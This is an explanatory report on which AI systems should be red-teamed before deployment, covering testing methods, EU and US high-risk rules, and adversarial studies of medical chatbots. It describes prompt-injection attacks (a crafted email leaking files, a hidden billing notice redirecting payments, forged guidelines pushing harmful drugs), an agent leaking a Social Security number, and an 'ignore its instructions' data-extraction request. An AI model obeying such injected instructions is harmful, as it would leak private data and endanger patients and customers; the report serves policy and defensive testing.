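# Which AI systems should be red-teamed before deployment

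## What is red-teaming, and when does deployment begin?

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find harmful failures in an AI system by attacking it, or by using it as carelessly as real people will. Human testers or automated tools might try to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, or make an AI office assistant send money to the wrong account. The developer receives a report of what worked and can fix the failures before outsiders find them. AI developers already do some of this by choice. Whether some of them should be required to do it before anyone uses their systems depends partly on what counts as red-teaming and when deployment begins, and people use both terms loosely.

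### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose Cold War simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA) set independent teams to attack classified computer systems as an enemy would, and in the 1990s other organisations hired similar groups, then known as "tiger teams". After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon gave red teams the broader job of arguing against the prevailing view before commanders acted on it.

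When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) officially defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws it listed included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, pointed out that this was much broader than the usual security meaning, since the testing did not have to concern security or even use adversarial methods. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the term is still used broadly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026)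 reports that it is applied to many practices, including automated runs that are hard to tell apart from ordinary benchmarks.

### What other tests find

Red-teaming is one of several tests, and the others catch problems it misses. A hospital might want a chatbot on its website to tell patients how urgently they need care.

A benchmark would test the chatbot on a fixed set of written cases and produce an error rate that the hospital could compare with those of rival products. Red-teamers adapt to what they see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they can design inputs for the particular system and search for its worst behaviour. The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100 conversations. The chance that 1,000 independent test conversations all go well is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean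 result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If the dangerous advice comes once in a million conversations, the same clean result would occur 99.9% of the time, and the hospital would learn almost nothing from it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) used similar reasoning to audit eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

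Penetration testers would attack the computers around the chatbot and might find an unpatched server that no conversation could reveal, but they might never talk to the chatbot. Real attackers use whichever way in is easiest. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and the AI teams did not report scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses.

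A bias audit compares results between groups of people. It could show that the chatbot underrates chest pain in women, a pattern invisible in any single conversation. Clinical validation checks the chatbot's advice against what happened to real patients, so it catches medical errors that occur even when everyone uses the chatbot honestly. In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements, such as those of the EU AI Act on documentation and human oversight. This would expose missing records. A red team finds failures that can occur even when those records are complete, such as the chatbot giving one patient's notes to a visitor who claims to be a nurse.

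Standards bodies treat red-teaming as separate from verification and validation. The ISO/IEC (2025) series on testing AI covers verification and validation in one part and red-teaming in another. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which Majumdar and colleagues cite, regards AI red-teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation. A duty to red-team would therefore have to add to the other checks rather than replace them.

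### Testing a model and testing a system

An AI system is a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, data, tools, permissions and users. Some attacks, such as jailbreaks, need only the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety restrictions. Prompt injection usually needs a system that reads material its user did not write, because the attacker hides instructions in that material for the system to obey. *pikit* (2026) describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant Copilot in which a crafted email caused the assistant to leak files without the user clicking anything.

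An experiment with live agents shows how a system can fail even when its model seems sound. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, storage and command-line access, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. In one case, the team planted an email containing a Social Security number and bank details in the mailbox of an agent's fictional owner. The agent refused when someone other than the owner asked for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the whole email, it disclosed it unredacted. A tester who talked only to the model would probably have seen the refusal and recorded a pass, because the leak depended on the agent's access to the mailbox.

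Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in *Mind the Gap*, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They took 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. A second AI then rewrote each request up to four times based on the model's answers, and 15 of the 38 succeeded. The researchers then placed the model inside a sales-analysis system with six agents, a code interpreter and web search, and retried 15 of the requests that had failed. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average at steps where the system was calling a tool, and 37% of the time at other steps.

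Those rates need careful interpretation because the researchers inserted their attacks straight into the system's working context, which an outsider may find hard to do, and allowed five rounds of rewriting instead of four. Successful attacks also lost 50% to 80% of their effect when reused. The 15 attacks that had beaten the model alone worked only 57% of the time on average when the researchers inserted them as user messages. A system can therefore be weaker or stronger than its model, so a test of the model is poor evidence about the system. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about security in general, that safe parts can form a vulnerable whole and good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

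Majumdar and colleagues base their account of red-teaming on a distinction between micro and macro levels. At the micro level, testers probe the limits of the model's abilities and look for unexpected behaviour. The macro level covers the system through seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During the data stage, it would look for ways to poison the training material, and at retirement it would look for sensitive records left in backups. They complain that AI companies mostly test a finished model and call that red-teaming, when the original purpose was to challenge a plan before anything was built.

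They are right that most of the neglected risk is at the macro level. But a legal duty to cover all seven stages would be hard to enforce, because it is much harder for an inspector to check whether anybody seriously questioned the idea two years earlier than whether a team attacked the finished system with its real tools and data. For a rule about testing before deployment, the most useful part of the macro level is the assembled system in the setting where people will use it.

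### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a wealth-management firm wants to give its staff an assistant that reads clients' portfolio pages, drafts letters and pays advisory fees.

The team starts with a threat model, a short description of who might cause harm, what they want and what they can access. Here the obvious attacker is someone who wants money and can put text on a page that the assistant reads. The threat model should also include a hurried employee who approves everything.

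The team then sets the scope by deciding which version it will test, with which tools, and what the testers may not touch. Security professionals call these limits rules of engagement. The assistant gets a copy of the payment system with no real money in it. The team also decides in advance what counts as a failure, because otherwise people argue about every result afterwards. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend this step in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, based on their work at the data company Scale AI.

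The choice of testers affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts participants in past exercises into expert red-teamers, experts in the field of use, and crowdworkers, with numbers ranging from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000. Some companies also bring in outsiders. Siva Kumar (2026) explains in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that Microsoft draws on universities, independent researchers and regional experts. A good team for the wealth manager might be two security specialists and someone who has processed fee payments for years.

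The testers then try their attacks, some by hand and some automated. They could reuse one from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), in which an automated attacker redirected a $2,500 payment by hiding a false billing notice on a portfolio page. The testers watch what the assistant does as well as what it writes, because an agent can answer politely while it sends data out through a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such an agent would pass a test of its text but fail a test of its actions.

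Scoring usually starts with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system break the rule under test. If 18 of 300 attempts redirect a payment, the rate is 6%. An attacker who can try 20 times, with the same odds each time, then has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that the rate also varies from session to session. The team should therefore repeat its runs. Oathout and colleagues score the request separately from the answer, because a mild answer to a dangerous request and a dangerous answer to a mild one are different problems. They also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Their method does distinguish between products. Across their 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading model with downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of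 the time, compared with less than 1% for the two best closed models.

The firm could train or instruct the assistant to ignore billing notices, but Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A more reliable approach is to add a control outside the model, by making the payment software accept only accounts that a person has already approved. The firm may also decide to accept some of the weaknesses found, and it should record those. Finally, the testers rerun the old attacks along with new variants, because a fix can block one wording of an attack but miss another, or stop the assistant from paying anybody.

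### When deployment begins

A rule that requires testing before deployment must define when deployment begins, and many AI systems go into use gradually. The hospital may first try its chatbot on 50 patients. Its staff would call that a pilot, but those patients can still get bad advice. A developer may release a product to 1% of its users and widen access over several weeks. This is a sensible way to learn, since real users do things that testers don't think of, but it also makes the early users part of the test.

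An agent can also cause harm before any customer uses it, for example by deleting files or misusing passwords inside the company that built it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents that occur while developers are still training and evaluating powerful agents.

Systems also change after release. If a developer swaps in a newer model or connects an assistant to a calendar, the old test results no longer describe the product. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says that a tested and repaired system is "safer" in the areas the testers examined, not generally "safe". A change of purpose is easier to miss because the software may stay the same. If an employer starts using a writing assistant to rank job applicants, the provider's tests don't cover that use, and only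 the employer knows this.

For this reason, one test by the provider is often not enough. The European standards body ETSI covers both providers and operators in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a summary by HackerOne, which sells such testing, the standard requires security tests before release and expects operators to test again before they deploy.

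The most defensible definition is that deployment begins when a failure could first harm someone outside the test team. By that standard, a pilot with real patients is deployment, and so is internal use with live passwords. A later change should count as a new deployment if it gives attackers a new way in or something new to gain. Giving the system access to a payment account does both, while correcting a spelling mistake does neither.

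Which systems to test is harder to settle than when to test them. MITRE wanted independent red-teaming to be compulsory for "high-risk" systems before federal agencies bought them, but people disagree about where the risk comes from. One reason to require testing is the sector, since a mistake in a hospital or a court can cost someone their health or liberty. Another is autonomy, meaning the system can make payments or delete records without a person approving each step. The third is the capability of the underlying model. Executive Order 14110, for example, singled out models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, even if their developers had added safeguards. A small triage tool might qualify only because of its sector, and an expenses agent only because of its autonomy, while a powerful model could qualify because of its capability before anyone had connected it to anything.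 The proposed extension to medium-impact systems is meant for those that meet none of these criteria but still hold intimate data or talk to children all day.

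## How do current rules decide which uses are high-stakes, and what testing do they then require?

Most rules on high-stakes AI classify systems by their purpose. Two do so in detail. The European Union's AI Act binds companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, and a 2025 White House memo binds US federal agencies. Both define a class of high-stakes uses and require tests before a system in that class goes into service. Neither explicitly requires red-teaming for those systems. It is harder to say whether their general testing requirements amount to a red-teaming requirement, and the answer differs between the two.

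### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. Its strictest rules for systems, such as those on risk management, human oversight and security, cover only systems it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 6* page, part of an official online edition of the Act, gives two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

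Article 6(1) classes an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a product, or a "safety component" of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, which apply to toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, among other things. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, usually a notified body, which is an organisation that a national government has approved to check products before sale.

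Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk can depend on whether it counts as a safety component. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a monitor that shuts equipment down when gas builds up. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is therefore a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not, because it could at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

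The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put much of this into the Act itself in July 2026. It excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. It also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of issues such as radio interference.

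Some product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it follows official technical standards. Even if the manufacturer chooses this easier procedure, the European Commission's draft would still treat the AI inside as high-risk, because the law marks out the product for extra scrutiny.

Article 6(2) covers uses, regardless of the product they come in. Annex III groups them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the specific uses it lists count as high-risk. The list includes tools that score a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not tools that score companies from their balance sheets. The European Commission's draft excludes the company tools even when the lender also assesses the owner backing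 the loan, reasoning that the company receives the credit. The owner could still lose a lot if the assessment is wrong. The Commission can extend the list only through secondary legislation, after weighing the factors in Article 7(2).

### Intended purpose, and the exemption

Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can therefore work out its duties before launch, and an inspector can check the answer by reading those documents. However, because the provider writes them, it can influence how its system is classified.

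The European Commission's draft tries to stop providers from avoiding high-risk classification with a disclaimer alone. Any limit on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. Otherwise, the high-risk uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if the system can plainly perform them. For example, if a company sells a general-purpose assistant as suitable for any office task and its sales videos show the assistant ranking job applicants, a line in the terms of service ruling out recruitment would not exclude that use from the intended purpose.

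Customers can also make a system high-risk by changing its use. An employer that turns an ordinary writing assistant into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then disclose known failure modes and give the employer technical access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and the employer would then have to test the product without the provider's help.

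The more serious weakness for red-teaming is that foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. The European Commission points out that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition a use outside the intended purpose. A provider must evaluate such misuse once its system is classified as high-risk, but the misuse does not count towards that classification. An email assistant that leaks its owner's files to anyone who sends it a cleverly worded message has the kind of flaw red-teamers look for, yet it can stay outside the high-risk class as long as nobody markets it for a listed use.

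Human approval does not change a system's initial classification. The European Commission reasons that a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. If a recruiter confirms every rejection a screening tool suggests, the tool still screens applicants.

Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must fit one of four descriptions:

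- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment on the Annex III list.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives sorting documents and supplying regulatory references as the draft's examples of tasks exempt from high-risk classification. A provider cannot use the exemption by splitting a decision-making system into harmless-looking modules. The European Commission would assess linked modules together if their joint output influences a decision, and would treat groups of AI agents the same way.

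The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score or rank individuals do this, so the exemption probably helps few tools other than clerical ones. The rule is sensible because a provider could otherwise describe almost any score as "preparatory" to a human decision.

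The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before launch, show it to the authorities if they ask, and enter the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form.

All the examples from the draft guidelines could still change. Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came more than three months late. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page, they were still drafts in September 2026. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because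 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Cars, aircraft, machinery and the new dates

Some of the most dangerous AI systems are high-risk under the Act but largely exempt from its requirements. The Act's testing duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, including those for cars and aircraft, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply to the products they cover. The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component because it could steer a car into a collision, but the Act does not govern how the carmaker tests it.

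The EU plans for the sector laws to absorb equivalent requirements over time. For aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules. Aviation regulators therefore have more freedom under that wording than a maker of medical devices has under the Act.

Machinery joined this group in July 2026, when the Omnibus moved it from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament and Council wanted to spare manufacturers from two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of factory robots should therefore have similar duties under a different law, if the Commission acts on time.

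The products that remain in Section A may also lose some of the Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and how far the Act's articles, including those on testing and security, still apply in those cases. Medical-device law is an obvious candidate because it has long had rules on risk management.

None of the Act's high-risk testing duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

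If a provider sells even one unit of a product before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private customers have no such deadline. This exception may matter less for AI than for lifts, since software companies rarely go years without changing a product. But it gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, some of which might improve security.

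### The US test: a principal basis for a decision

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the US government's rules for its own agencies. It is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and programmes. The memo does not bind private companies or cover national security systems, and its requirements for high-stakes uses do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

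The memo calls its class "high-impact AI". A use belongs in it if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
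- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The memo lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some involve physical danger, such as the movement of robots and vehicles, the handling of hazardous chemicals, and the safety functions of critical infrastructure. In healthcare, the list covers diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients, and the medically relevant functions of devices. It also covers predictions about crime and reoffending, immigration risk assessments, eligibility for benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. Translation is included when it directly informs an agency's decision; a mistranslated answer in an asylum interview, for example, could do as much damage as a bad risk score.

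The presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision. It settles that the decision is serious but not how much the AI contributed, so an agency can still argue that its staff give the output little weight. An official must submit that conclusion in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who may overrule it, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

An official deciding benefit claims might see an AI fraud score beside ten other pieces of information. Under the EU approach, whether this use is high-stakes depends on what the provider built the score for. Under the US approach, it depends on how much the score counts in the official's decision, which is closer to what matters for the claimant. The US test can also catch a use the vendor never advertised, because the agency knows how it uses the tool. But influence is hard to measure, and people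 tend to underestimate how much a number on a screen affects them. The EU test is easier to check, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper.

The memo sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This is a strong sanction for a testing rule, and it already applies, whereas the EU's duties do not start until December 2027.

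The minimum practices have two exceptions. The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must recertify each waiver every year. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer has approved them, though the agency should still let people opt out "when possible" and follow the minimum practices "where practicable". The pilot exemption is hard to defend for a system that can injure someone, because a pilot exposes real people to the system's failures.

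### Does a duty to test include a duty to attack?

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the EU's main testing duty. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

A threshold of this kind works well for ordinary errors. Suppose the maker of a medical tool decides that it may underrate no more than 1% of critically ill patients. If the tool underrates none of 299 randomly chosen critically ill patients, the maker can be 95% confident that it meets the threshold, because a tool that underrated 1% of them would have a slightly less than 5% chance of making no such errors in 299 cases. But the calculation assumes that future patients resemble the sample, and an attacker doesn't pick cases at random. If an odd phrase in a patient's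 notes always causes the tool to underrate the patient, the test will almost certainly miss it, and anyone who knows the phrase can use it every time.

Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The step that requires safety measures refers only to the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they have evaluated from both intended use and misuse. Providers probably have to address both, though one that wanted to do less could cite the earlier step.

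*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists several threats, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the general wording, since an attacker who hides instructions in an email is trying to alter what the system does.

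A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers errors and faults that arise without any attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A model's outputs can change unexpectedly because someone has manipulated its inputs or training data, or because the real world no longer resembles the data it learned from. A provider can infer little about one problem from good results on the other, so it needs evidence on both.

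Neither article mentions red-teaming or adversarial testing, but together they can reasonably be read as requiring some. Article 9 requires testing to ensure compliance with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 15's requirement that systems withstand attacks. A provider would find it hard to show this without adversarial testing.

However, Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators did not use that phrase for high-risk systems. Article 15 also leaves the choice of defences to the provider, "where appropriate". A provider could describe its access controls, test the system against a public collection of known attacks, and say that it has done enough.

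The first argument is stronger on whether any attack testing is necessary, and the second is stronger on how much. On a fair reading, the Act requires evidence that a high-risk system resists attack, and for most systems built on language models, that evidence has to include some attempts to attack them. The Act does not specify who should make those attempts, how long they should last, or whether testers must adapt their attacks to the system's responses. A fixed set of old attacks might satisfy the law, although it would be closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. Technical standards will probably settle much of this, because a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. The delay in producing those standards is the main reason for the new dates.

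The Omnibus also lets a system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's formal declaration of conformity covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it risks letting conventional security evidence replace tests of the AI itself, which ordinary cyber red teams seldom attack, according to the review by Sinha and colleagues.

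Red-teaming appears once in the Omnibus, as something the law permits. The new regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to its preamble, testers may lawfully try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check whether it complies, where national law allows this. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems. It covers any provider whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce either kind of material and lacks adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, those safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce the problem, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get round them. A provider probably couldn't demonstrate that without making such attempts itself. An ordinary image generator may therefore need red-teaming more clearly under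 the ban than a recruitment tool will under the high-risk rules.

The US memo requires less. Under section 4(b), agencies must develop tests and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and identify the expected benefits. The section sets no thresholds and does not mention attacks. Elsewhere in the memo, the Office of Management and Budget lists deliberate manipulation by an adversary among the sources of AI risk and requires agencies to monitor the security of systems after deployment. An agency that took the whole memo into account might decide to red-team, but it could meet section 4(b) with a trial in which everyone uses the system honestly.

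The memo also covers vendors that will not share their code or model. The agency can send queries to the system and study the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and receive the results. A red team can use the first method, since each answer can inform the next query. In the second, the vendor runs a fixed test on its own product.

### South Korea and Colorado

Other governments have copied the idea of a high-stakes class without requiring red-teaming for it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending. Operators must have a risk management plan, provide human oversight and keep records of what they have done. They can also ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system belongs in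 the class, which reduces reliance on self-assessment.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was mainly concerned with discrimination, covered systems that are a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. It included red-teaming in a legal defence that a company could use if the state took action. The company had to have discovered the violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming, fixed it, and followed a recognised risk management framework. Rewarding companies for what they find is a good idea, because a bare duty to test gives them a reason not to look very hard. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 while the argument over its contents went on, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

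### A triage tool under both regimes

Suppose a company sells a tool for hospital emergency departments. It reads a patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's typed notes, and suggests a level of urgency from one to five. A nurse confirms or changes the level. The buyers include a public hospital in Lyon and a US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital.

The Lyon tool is high-risk under both Annex III and Annex I. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers emergency patient triage. Annex I also applies because the tool is medical-device software that informs treatment decisions, so it would normally need a notified body's approval. The nurse's confirmation does not change the tool's high-risk status. The company could not use the Article 6(3) exemption because the tool evaluates each patient's health from personal data, which is profiling. In any case, that exemption applies only to the Annex III route.

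Under the Omnibus, the provider of a system that falls under both annexes follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law. The Omnibus does not expressly state which start date applies. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, seems to follow from the wording, because the tool is high-risk under Annex III regardless of any other classification. If the company puts the tool on the market before that date and does not change the design, the Lyon hospital's version could have until August 2030 to comply.

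The veterans' hospital uses its tool to assess patients' risk, which the memo presumes is a high-impact use. If nurses usually accept the level the tool suggests, its output is a principal basis for deciding who sees a doctor first, and the use is high-impact. If nurses choose a level before seeing the tool's suggestion, an official might document that the use is not high-impact. The memo would not apply to a private hospital in Texas that bought the same software, although medical-device rules might.

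The two regimes would then require the following.

| What someone must check | EU AI Act (company) | M-25-21 (veterans' department) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance before use | Tests against measures and probability thresholds set in advance | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with no set thresholds |
| Foreseeable misuse | Evaluation of the risks | Not specified |
| Effects on particular groups | Consideration of children and other vulnerable people | Impact assessment covering privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
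| Errors and faults | As much resilience as possible | A fail-safe where practicable |
| Attacks | Resilience required, with no test method named | No attack test before use, but monitoring of security afterwards |
| Independent review | Notified body, under medical-device law | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool |
| Red-teaming by name | No | No |

The company could not use the Cyber Resilience Act shortcut for this product, because that law excludes medical devices. But the veterans' department could start with a three-month pilot in one emergency department and delay the tests until the pilot ended, if its chief AI officer agreed.

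A red team would start with the typed notes, because they are the easiest input to manipulate. Patients might learn from an online forum that a certain description of chest pain moves them up the queue and others down. If nurses paste in referral letters, someone could hide an instruction to the tool in one of them. A tired nurse might paste in the previous patient's notes, so the testers could check whether the tool detects a mismatch, such as a pregnancy recorded for an 80-year-old man.

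For the Lyon hospital, testing the hidden instruction falls under Article 15, and testing the forum trick and the pasting mistake arguably falls under foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Whether the company has to run these tests will depend on what the notified body accepts as proof. At the veterans' hospital, the department could test the tool on several thousand past patients, record good results, and comply with section 4(b) without running any of these tests.

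## What do adversarial tests find in healthcare, transport, infrastructure and criminal justice?

The usual reason for wanting to red-team every AI system in some sectors is that a wrong answer there can kill someone or put them in prison. That risk justifies thorough testing, but it does not by itself justify adversarial testing. For the triage tool in Lyon, a trial on past patients or a comparison of its results for men and women might find more of the dangerous errors at a lower cost. A duty to red-team makes sense where attacks find failures that other tests miss, which depends more on the kind of system than on the sector.

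### Medical advice and medical devices

Hospitals use AI to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and draft clinical notes. Many patients also consult chatbots on their own. Possible harms include missed diagnoses, dangerous drugs and leaked records.

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 222 questions of the sort people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, and put them to four public chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, compared the 888 answers with what a board-certified specialist would write. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of those from Llama and GPT-4o as unsafe, meaning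 that following them could harm a patient. Advice to drink salty broth during an illness, for example, was unsafe because a parent might give the broth to a week-old baby.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Only one physician judged each question, and the study did not include doctors' answers for comparison.

Draelos and colleagues call their study red-teaming, but it is closer to a benchmark with expert markers, because the researchers asked plain questions, made no attempt to attack the models and stopped after the first answer. The markers could object to anything, though, which few medical benchmarks allow. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians listed that particular danger beforehand. As Draelos and colleagues point out, there are endless ways to give bad advice, so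 a list of known dangers will miss most of them.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) attacked three inexpensive models. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a condition and asks what to take. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an attack and three times without, for 216 conversations. In each attack, they added hidden instructions to the patient's request. Some instructions used the patient's own details to promote a plausible remedy, such as red ginseng. Others cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses in favour of drugs that the patient should never take.

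The models recommended the harmful treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without an attack (3.7%). In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

These results are strong evidence for adversarial testing of medical chatbots. A hospital that tried the same 12 cases with honest patients would have seen bad answers in 3.7% of conversations, and would not have learned that an attacker could raise the rate to 94.4%.

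Larger models did little better in a small follow-up in October 2025. The team tried to make GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5 and Gemini and in four of five on Claude. With only five attempts per model, the true success rates are uncertain. An attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about 5% of the time.

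The follow-up also assumed that an attacker had put malicious code in the patient's browser, which rewrote messages before they reached the model. Code with that much control could probably have shown the patient a fake answer directly, so the experiment is better evidence that models rely on forged medical sources than that anyone will attack patients this way.

But forged sources can reach a model by easier routes. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes instructions hidden in images, metadata and invisible characters, all of which could be in files a hospital receives from outside. An attacker may also want data rather than bad advice. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. Someone testing clinical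 accuracy would have no reason to include that request.

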